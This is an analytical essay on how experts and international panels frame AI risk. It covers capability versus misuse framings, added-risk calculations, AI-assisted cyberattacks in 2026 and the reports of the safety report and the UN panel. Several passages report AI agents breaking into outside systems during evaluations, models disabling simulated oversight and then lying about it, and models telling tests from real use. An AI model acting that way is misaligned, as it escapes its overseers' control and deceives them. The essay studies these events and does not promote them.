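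The panel also forecast when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups agree closely, but these experts, unlike those in the 2023 project, were not chosen for being worried.

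Agreement about timing has not produced agreement about danger. Superforecasters expected this kind of AI slightly sooner than the experts did, yet 70 per cent of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of the experts. A high rating on the impact scale could also mean either a wonderful outcome or a terrible one. These forecasts therefore can't show whether the two groups' estimates of extinction risk have converged.

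Forecasts of timing can also reverse quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two prominent forecasters of rapid AI progress, moved their predictions later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Even when people accept a measurement, they can disagree about what follows from it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes this problem for tests of whether AI can do AI research. Some people expect such an ability to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

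The question of control is still open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced systems would seek power, and concludes that concern about existential risk is greater than the arguments for it justify. Progress in AI has also strengthened the case for attending to present harms, because a more capable system that more people use can do more damage through bias or fraud. Silva and Oduro's criticism of AI safety, published in November 2026 after most of that year's advances, does not depend on AI being weak.

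### How far "ambiguity" fits

"Ambiguity" is a better name for the position of people who have to make one decision that serves both control and justice than for a disagreement about how likely extinction is. A regulator could learn the exact probability that people will lose control of AI and still have to decide whether the law should also determine who benefits from the technology and who bears its burdens. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 20 per cent and someone who gives it 0.12 per cent are answering the same question and disagree mostly about causes and future events, so "ambiguity" is the wrong name for their disagreement.

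One can object that this second problem would hardly matter if people knew the facts. If the risk of extinction turned out to be one in a billion, nobody would need to divide a budget between the two concerns. If it turned out to be 50 per cent within ten years, almost everyone would put it first, including most people who now study discrimination. On this view, the rival frames survive only because the evidence is missing, and calling the dispute a case of ambiguity makes it easier for both sides not to look for it.

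This objection is strong, and it is right about extreme probabilities, but it is less convincing for those in between. If everyone agreed that the risk was 1 per cent this century and that more testing could reduce it slightly, the official who can afford only one testing team would still have to choose between checking for unequal treatment and checking for disobedience. He or she also has to choose now, and answering the best question that the institute's participants found for 2030 would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

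## Does the danger lie in what a model can do or in what people do with it?

Suppose a government has set aside money to stop criminals from using AI to attack hospitals' computers. It could keep developers from releasing models that are good at breaking into computers, or it could pursue the criminals and help hospitals repair their systems. The first option fits the *capability framing*, in which the problem is what a model can do. The second fits the *misuse framing*, in which the problem is what people do with a model and how easily their surroundings let them do harm.

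### Tests and thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly follow the capability framing. Developers test their models for a list of dangerous abilities, and must add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a set threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes such if-then rules as typical of the industry.

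Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, according to the company's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In biology, for example, the model must give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. So even this threshold depends partly on people, because a tester has to know or assume what a novice could already achieve with a textbook and a search engine.

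Acting on the model has practical advantages. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a government knows whom to regulate. One change to a model reaches all its users, and developers can test the model before anyone gets hurt.

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the non-profit SaferAI, object that developers measure abilities rather than risk. A developer that finds a dangerous ability and adds a safeguard cannot say how much harm the safeguard prevents. Standard tests also tend to examine abilities one at a time, while the harm from a real attack depends on how the attacker combines them and on who the target is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's policy names biological threats and offensive cybersecurity as dangerous capabilities but gives no method for working out how they would lead to harm.

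### What a model cannot know about its user

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for looking beyond the model to how people use it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a fraudulent email may be word for word the same as an honest one. It might remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent such frauds by changing the model only if it refused to write emails at all, which would deprive honest users of a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the filters that catch bad messages, whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

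Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts this argument into a wider view of AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. On this view, governments should invest in *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and reject *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. If a country relies on keeping a model secret and somebody steals it, there is no second defence. Nonproliferation also leaves a few companies with more power.

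Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They originally gave intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the image consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images.

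This correction changes the argument more than they acknowledge. If a developer may block nude images without knowing which are harmful, then a model may also refuse requests without information about the user, as long as honest users lose little by it. That holds for drawing nudes but not for writing emails, where they would lose a great deal. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting where people use it, and that general rules against either are unhelpful. That seems right, but it leaves open how to compare the measures.

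### Added risk

One way to compare them is to estimate *added risk*, the harm expected with a model available minus the harm expected without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this comparison, which they called "marginal risk", for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot take it back or see what people do with it. Opponents of releasing weights listed crimes that a model could assist. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much more criminals could do with an open model than they already could with closed models or older technology such as web search.

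They examined seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured this difference. The studies had also looked at different parts of the question under different assumptions, which helps explain why they seemed to disagree. If one team measures how many flaws a model finds in software and another measures how fast companies repair them, both can be right even if only one sounds alarmed.

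Murray and colleagues break the risk of cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done if it does. They multiply these to get the expected harm. We can simplify by combining the first two factors into the number of attacks and counting each success as one loss. With invented numbers for one year, the result might be:

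| Situation | Attacks | Chance of success | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| With the model | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| With the model, half as many attacks | 150 | 3% | 4.5 |
| With the model, half the chance of success | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 |

The added risk is 9 − 2 = 7 losses. If the model had only made attacks more frequent, there would have been 6 losses, or 4 more than without it. If it had only made them more successful, there would have been 3 losses, or 1 more. The remaining 2 come from the combination, because the extra attacks are also more likely to succeed, so there is no single correct way to divide the 7 losses between more frequent attacks and more successful ones.

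Halving the number of attacks and halving the success rate both leave 4.5 losses. We can calculate how much each change would reduce losses, but that doesn't settle who should make it. The police could reduce the number of attacks by arresting the attackers, and a developer could do so by closing suspicious accounts. Hospitals could lower the success rate by repairing their systems, and the developer could lower it by withholding its most capable model.

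Added risk is a poor target unless someone also looks at the total. Suppose a developer's safeguards halve the number of attacks people make when the model is available. There are then 4.5 losses, and there would have been 2 without the model, so the added risk falls to 2.5. Now suppose instead that hospitals halve the success rate of every attack. There are again 4.5 losses, but there would have been only 1 without the model, so the added risk is 3.5. An official who looked only at added risk would prefer the developer's safeguards, although the same number of hospitals suffer either way.

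The answer also depends on what we compare a model with. If a slightly weaker model that causes 8.5 losses is already freely available, releasing the new one adds only half a loss. Each release in a long series could seem acceptable by this comparison, even if together they raise the losses from 2 to 9.

Developers and researchers still use the comparison for models with downloadable weights. When OpenAI prepared to release such a model in 2025, it put more emphasis than before on how much the model added to existing technology, because it would have few ways to intervene after release. It used models from other companies, including DeepSeek R1, as the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends such comparisons but reports that most evaluations still don't make them systematically. It also warns that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much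 harm will follow, since people can later modify the model and weaken its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Murray and colleagues tried to put real numbers into the formula for nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated harm, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across all nine. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario and disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many people would attack, than about probabilities of success. Better information about criminals might therefore narrow the range of estimates more than another test of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise complain that researchers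 know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that the attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost. They were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences, along with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

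These facts support three definitions of the problem:

| What is the problem? | Facts at the centre | Remedies that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models are too easy to obtain. | Open models are cheap and their safeguards are weak. | Tests, thresholds and limits on release |
| Criminals are abusing useful tools. | Resellers provide access illegally, and attackers misuse defensive software. | Police work and stricter rules on access |
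| Organisations have neglected their computers. | The weaknesses are old and most have known remedies. | Repairs, monitoring and new equipment |

The last two belong to the misuse framing, but they focus on different people. A government could make progress on one and leave the other untouched, for example by closing down every illegal reseller without repairing any hospital's computers. The same is true of illegal pumping and excessive consumption in the Guadiana.

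The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, emphasised neglect. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Horne as saying that the risk comes from vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", not from new attack methods invented by AI. The agency's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience. But Horne also said that attackers can now find and exploit these vulnerabilities on a scale that was once unimaginable. Someone who favours limits on models could quote the same speech, because AI can now do more with these old vulnerabilities.

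The finding that the attacks were not novel therefore doesn't show that the models added little risk. In the invented example, the model makes no new kind of attack possible, but losses still rise from 2 to 9. Learning that an attack was preventable also does little for a hospital that lacks the money or staff to prevent the next one.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "capability". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying both that the tools offer "no new capability" and that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". We can remove the contradiction by avoiding the word. The tools let a typical attacker do familiar things faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply, but not new kinds of things.

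A rise in AI-assisted attacks also does not necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall. Some of the attackers might have done the same thing by hand, in which case AI made the attacks faster but added no victims. Early in November, Martin reported that software makers were finding many more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit correspondingly more of them. Estimating the added risk would require comparing all the losses that autumn with the losses expected without AI, which the agency's report does not attempt.

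A week later the agency emphasised the models in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had built a simulated company network and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The NCSC had previously forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

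The test shows what these models can do in favourable conditions. The institute had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. The network was smaller than most companies', and nobody was defending it. The institute also gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The test doesn't measure how often criminals would succeed against a real company with a security team.

Yet the agency responded to this evidence about models by advising organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and repair the rest within hours, not by asking for limits on the models. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended using tests this way, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. So an official can accept evidence from the capability framing and still choose a remedy from the misuse framing.

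A model is also becoming harder to separate from its use. The AI company Anthropic expects that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly stand out by the software they build around a model. Testing the model alone could then underestimate what a skilled user can do with it, but if the test includes the best available software, it also measures the user's work.

### Harm without a malicious user

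The misuse framing assumes that somebody wants to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates misuse from *misalignment*, in which a system pursues goals that differ from what people intended. A misaligned system can cause harm even when everyone involved meant well, so there may be no criminal to arrest.

Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations. The evaluators were trying to find out what the models could do, not to break into anyone's system.

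A list of dangerous abilities doesn't fully cover cases where a model acts without being asked. Two models may be equally good at breaking into other people's computers, while only one tends to do so unprompted. Developers therefore need to test a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

Defences against human attackers still help against misaligned models, because a well-protected computer is hard for either to break into. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think the main protection against misalignment also lies outside the model. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in minor ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

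The summer's incidents weaken this second argument somewhat. The models reached systems outside the test during evaluations, when failures are supposed to be safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also reports that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. These findings don't make a catastrophe likely, but people cannot take for granted that organisations will discover a dangerous tendency while the stakes are low.

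Added risk is harder to estimate for such cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method that Murray and colleagues use, notes that the idea applies differently to a loss of control over AI because there is no baseline. For attacks on hospitals, an analyst can start from the attacks that criminals carried out before they had AI. A loss of control over AI can't happen without AI, so the whole risk is added risk and there is no past rate to start from.

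### What the evidence could settle

One factual question is whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated methods of finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that attackers would benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet rely on AI systems that act on their own. If Chismon is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's condition has been met, at least for a while.

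Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, had already moved a little in that direction. It accepts that AI may upset the balance and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. It still puts resilience first, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on release cannot keep a capability from criminals for long.

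How much a delay helps is also a factual question. KBY Technologies cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that open models are four to six months behind. In the invented example, keeping the model from attackers for six months would prevent 3.5 losses. If the hospitals used those months to halve the success rate of attacks, there would then be 4.5 losses a year instead of 9. If they did nothing, all the harm would still come, six months later. Limits on release and better defences can therefore support each other, depending on how people use the extra time.

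Evidence cannot settle who should bear the burden of preventing harm. Even if defences and limits on release each prevented 4.5 losses at the same price, people could disagree about which was fairer. Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on release burden companies that have harmed nobody and deprive the public of a useful tool. But in their 2024 essay they admitted that defences impose a great burden on the rest of society, and said that developers have a moral duty to bear some of it. A hospital that has to replace its computers because of a new model could reasonably ask why it should pay rather than the company that profits from the model.

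Narayanan and Kapoor think evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences in worldview among experts who argue over whether AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. This fits uneasily with their description of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could help us find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. If the comparison holds, the uncertainty is epistemic, and people who keep their positions whatever researchers find are being stubborn rather than answering a different question.

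People with opposite views of AI can also support the same policy. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that *because* AI is so unusual, a country must not let its defences fall behind its adversaries' attacks. Both sides could vote for the same budget to protect hospitals.

"Ambiguity" fits this split less well than the split between present harms and existential risk. By the four-question test, the two sides differ somewhat in framing, since "models have made attacks cheap" and "hospitals have neglected their computers" can both be true. But both sides want fewer successful attacks, and they can use the same formula to compare what each measure would achieve. There is no such common unit for comparing an injustice to one patient with a small change in the chance of extinction. Most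 of the disagreement about cyberattacks is over which measures work, how long their effects last and who should pay for them. The first two are factual questions.

The word "ambiguity" fits better here in one respect. Researchers on present harms and on existential risk can mostly work without each other, but a developer, a police force and a hospital all affect whether the same attack succeeds. If the hospital sees the attacks as a problem with models and the developer sees them as a problem with hospitals, each may wait for the other to act. More data on the attacks would not settle who should act, so they would have to agree on that themselves or a legislature would have to decide for them.

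## How should an international assessment report rival framings of AI risk?

When people cannot agree on who should prevent a harm, governments often ask an international group of experts for an assessment. The experts can misreport a disagreement in two ways. If they treat a difference of framing as a gap in evidence, they will ask for more studies, which probably won't settle the disagreement. If they treat a factual dispute as a difference of framing, people may stop looking for an answer they could have found. For instance, researchers can measure whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, but a government would see little reason to fund this research if its advisers attributed the disagreement to different framings.

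Two international groups now assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The other is a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, and neither recommends particular policies. Even so, they describe the problem quite differently.

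### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers emerging risks, defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The 2025 edition "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Bengio, Clare and colleagues now leave these subjects to others, including the UN panel, because they think governments most need help where scientific understanding is most limited.

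This division of work is reasonable, and they state it openly. But thin evidence is a reason to study a risk and doesn't show how much the risk matters. A minister who reads only this report will find a section on loss of control and none on discrimination, and could easily conclude that discrimination is the smaller problem.

The report groups risks by how the harm comes about: somebody misuses a system, a system malfunctions, or widespread use disrupts society. If it grouped them by who gets hurt, women whose faces appear in fake sexual images might have their own chapter instead of sharing a section with victims of fraud and blackmail.

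A footnote further limits the section on loss of control to the *active* kind, in which a system undermines people's attempts to oversee it. It leaves out the *passive* kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually stop making important decisions themselves. Bengio and colleagues discuss something similar under human autonomy, so a reader who wants to know how people might lose control of AI has to combine the two sections. The passive kind resembles the accumulative route to catastrophe described by Kasirzadeh, who belonged to the writing group.

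Bengio and colleagues explain why experts disagree about loss of control by citing "disagreements about future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories". These disagreements are about facts, as were most of those about extinction among forecasters and podcast guests, so the classification seems right.

The lists of "evidence gaps" at the end of each section are less reliable. The list for human autonomy includes "the lack of a consensus definition of autonomy", but researchers couldn't discover the right definition by experiment. They could avoid the word and measure separate things. People who define autonomy differently can all accept the finding, from a study the report cites, that clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

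Another supposed gap is the point at which models become "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation". Even if evidence one day showed that the probability was one in a thousand, it could not show whether that was sufficient, because the answer depends on how much people would give up to avoid the danger.

The definition of a misaligned system also allows different framings. Such a system acts against what somebody intended, and that somebody can be its developers, its users, a particular community or all of society. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software does what the managers want but gives poor patients the worst appointments. It is aligned with the managers but not with those patients. People who see alignment as a problem of control and people who see it as a problem of justice can both accept this definition without noticing that they have different problems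 in mind.

The contributors did not all think alike. Kapoor was in the writing group, and Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were among the senior advisers. According to the introduction, "contributors differ on some points", but readers cannot tell which points, or whether the disagreements were over the facts.

### The UN panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its AI panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

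The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July that covers seven domains, including human rights, culture, child safety and the economy as well as security. It therefore includes much of what Bengio and colleagues left out. For example, it describes a translation error involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which software turned a statement that a patient had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. But the panel leaves out autonomous weapons, because governments in the General Assembly limited it to non-military uses before its experts had looked at any evidence.

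The panel's task is "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". The panel reports a "broad consensus" among its members and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". As with the other report, readers cannot tell which points, if any, members did not endorse. The final chapter lists seven areas where evidence is missing but has no list of disagreements.

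When the panel does mention a disagreement, it can be hard to tell what kind it is. After describing several elections in which people used fake recordings or coordinated online activity, the panel says that some experts see AI-enabled interference and "others contest that characterization". The experts might disagree about whether AI was involved, whether it changed any votes, or what counts as interference. Researchers could investigate the first two questions, but the third is about how to define "interference".

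In other places the panel presents a choice of frame as a finding. It says that the effects of AI on work are "best framed around tasks, new work creation and job quality", and not simply as displacement. Economists have good reasons for this, since people have often found work in newly created occupations. But a translator who has lost most of her income may think displacement is the right frame. The panel also says that the unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system", including its tools, environment and users. People disagree about whether danger lies in a model or its use, and the panel takes a side without telling readers about the disagreement.

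The two groups explain one disagreement among economists differently. Bengio and colleagues say that many disputes come from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. The UN panel cites a large survey in which experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress still made very different economic forecasts. It concludes that the debate is about "how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". Both could be right, because the survey's headline forecasts were for 2030 and Bengio and colleagues also consider the long run. An official who read only one of the reports would commission different research depending on which one it was.

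In its preliminary report, the panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that an attempt at neutrality has therefore produced a political document. The criticism is partly fair. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also says, in a bullet point on page 38, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But governments are more likely to copy the definition into their laws than that statement.

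The panel's two co-chairs emphasised different problems when they presented the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The journalist Maria Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Their statements could both be true, since Bengio was talking about whether people can make AI safe and Ressa about whose interests shape it.

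Both groups also describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society vulnerable if they wait, but the panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of waiting. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A report that was supposed to avoid prescribing policy had become an argument for acting soon, and its one-sided version of the dilemma made this easier.

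### How governments renamed the problem

Governments have been negotiating how to define the problem since the first summit, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its declaration emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier of AI, though it also recognised fairness, privacy and human rights. In Seoul in 2024, governments put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the Indian summit as the first opportunity for the global South to lead on AI governance.

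The Paris meeting showed that the changes went beyond titles. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

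A new name is weak evidence of a new frame, because every host wants its summit to look original. The British institute also continued to test models for dangerous abilities. But a frame includes a view of what belongs to the problem, and a government changes that view when it says that bias is no longer part of an institute's work. The institute provides staff for the secretariat of Bengio's report, and the next edition left out bias too. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation, and the timing alone does not show that the institute influenced it.

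The forewords to that edition give three different views of its purpose, although all three writers could support the report. Bengio writes about understanding capabilities and risks. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, hopes that shared understanding will build trust, enable adoption and bring prosperity. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says that for India and the global South, safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and calls for fair access to computing power and data.

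### Ways to report a disagreement

The simplest option is to agree on one frame and write the whole report within it. This works when nobody seriously disputes what the problem is, as with sexual images of children. For AI's effects on work or loss of control over AI, somebody has to choose among rival frames, and readers may not notice the choice.

A panel could instead publish minority statements, as courts publish dissenting opinions, so that readers know where the consensus ends. This works well for factual disputes, because a dissenter can say which evidence the majority has misread and what result would change her mind. It works less well for differences of framing, because the majority and the minority may be answering different questions without either being mistaken. Also, only members can dissent, and a panel of 40 scientists and other experts may include nobody who would describe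 the problem as a Tigrinya-speaking patient would.

The panel could also set out its findings frame by frame. It would report one body of facts, then show which of them matter for each question people are asking. The report would be longer, and its editors would still have to decide which frames to include. But a minister could see that another country's delegation was asking a different question before accusing it of ignoring the evidence.

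In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people concerned with near-term and long-term risks should cooperate on AI policy without settling on a frame. They recommended seeking "incompletely theorized agreements", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreements on what to do among people who do not agree on the underlying reasons.

A legal duty to report serious AI incidents could be one such agreement. Someone who studies discrimination might support it to get a record of patients whom software wrongly refused treatment, while someone who fears losing control of AI might support it to get early warning of systems that evade oversight. Their different reasons would matter again when they had to decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

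This method suits a summit better than a scientific panel, because the panels are not allowed to recommend policies. A panel could still point out that people with different framings have reasons to support the same measure, and governments could then decide whether to adopt it. It seems best to combine these options: one agreed account of the facts, minority statements where members dispute the facts, and separate treatment of framings where members are asking different questions.

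### The precedent from biodiversity

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discusses biodiversity and climate change as precedents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He argues that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority if they do not balance the two.

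IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, has gone furthest in reporting several views of one subject. Its conceptual framework, which governments adopted in 2013, pairs terms from different traditions, such as "ecosystem goods and services" with "nature's gifts", and "biodiversity and ecosystems" with "Mother Earth".

The 2022 IPBES assessment of the diverse values of nature describes four ways people relate to nature. People who live *from* nature value the fish in a river as food. Those who live *with* nature may think the fish have a right to thrive whether or not anyone eats them. For people who live *in* nature, the river is part of the place they belong to, and those who live *as* nature regard it as part of themselves. IPBES does not say which of these views is correct. It also reports that, of more than 1,000 valuation studies its experts reviewed,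 74 per cent concentrated on nature's usefulness to people and only 6 per cent on people's relationships with it.

The precedent shows that governments can approve a text that contains several frames. In December 2022 they adopted a global biodiversity agreement that recognises that people understand nature in different ways, including as Mother Earth. IPBES may have helped bring about this wording, but some governments had been asking for such language for years. There is much less evidence that the assessment has changed decisions about particular rivers or forests. Its experts found that fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies reported any use in policy.

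The comparison with biodiversity is limited because the IPBES values assessment was mainly about what matters to people, whereas many disputes about AI are about what will happen. An AI panel that used the IPBES approach for every dispute would treat forecasts as if they were values.

### A specimen entry on loss of control

The two AI groups define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues mean that a system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the announcement of its first thematic brief.

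The brief is about a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident could count as a loss of control under the panel's definition. It would not count under the other definition, because people stopped it. An entry on this risk should define its terms first, so that readers don't mistake a dispute about words for one about the incident itself.

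| Part of the entry | Loss of control over AI agents | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | In a *temporary* loss of control, people can stop the system at a reasonable cost. In a *lasting* one, they cannot, or only at extreme cost. | Agreement on clearer words |
| Agreed facts | In laboratory tests, some models disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems, and people stopped them. | New observations, or errors in the old ones |
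| Open factual questions | How often do agents act against instructions outside tests? How far do training methods cause this? Would developers notice in time if a more capable system did it? How likely is a lasting loss of control by 2100? | Incident records, tests of different training methods, and results that both sides have named in advance |
| Differences of framing | Is the main question how to secure computers against agents, how to train agents that follow instructions, or who may release them and must answer for the damage? | Discussion among the people affected, or evidence that a question assumes something false |
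| Differences of value | What probability of a lasting loss is too high? How much benefit should people give up to reduce it? How much do future people count? | Public debate and political decisions |

The wording of the agreed facts matters because a description can introduce a frame. The UN panel's July report refers to models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". Bengio and colleagues write that, in a similar experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and made false statements. They define abilities such as deception by what a system observably does, without assuming that it has experiences. People who see the model as a schemer and people who see it as software following a badly written instruction can both accept this description of the experiment.

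The row on framing would also have helped readers of the panel's brief. The panel calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the breach, and says the "more insidious and grave concern" is that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both can be true of the same incident. The panel may be right that the second is more serious, but that depends partly on how later systems will behave, which is an open factual question. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control.

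The panel's next brief, in November 2026, dealt with capacity-building. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the problem as what countries need in order to benefit from AI. Publishing separate briefs on control and capacity presents each framing fairly. It does not help an official who has to fund both from one budget, but an entry that discusses the two framings together might.

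### False balance and lobbying

The editors should include a framing in the table only if it meets the conditions for a valid frame. Otherwise, this format could protect false claims. If a company says that its agents never act against instructions, for example, that is a factual claim. The editors should list it with the open factual questions and drop it once incident records show otherwise.

The factual rows should also show how strong the evidence is. IPBES labels its findings with terms such as "well established" and "unresolved", and an AI panel could do the same. If 38 of 40 members accept a finding, the entry should report that count and include the other two members' reasons, without giving those reasons half the space.

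A determined minority could still try to keep a finding listed as an open question for years. The panel could require dissenters to name a result that would change their minds, and take the finding off that list once the result is in. Members who refused to name one could publish a statement, but they could not delay the change.

Lobbying is harder to deal with. Companies already influence these assessments, sometimes for good reason, since they know the most about their own models. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the full version of the first safety report would take evidence from industry and civil society. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate", but readers cannot see which comments changed the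 text.

If the panel printed a framing with the names of its main supporters and what they stood to gain, other people could challenge it. For example, if developers said that break-ins by AI agents were mainly a problem of weak computer security, the table entry could note that this framing would leave hospitals and other organisations with most of the cost. But a developer could still benefit by telling a legislature that a UN panel had recognised its view, and leaving out the rest of the table.

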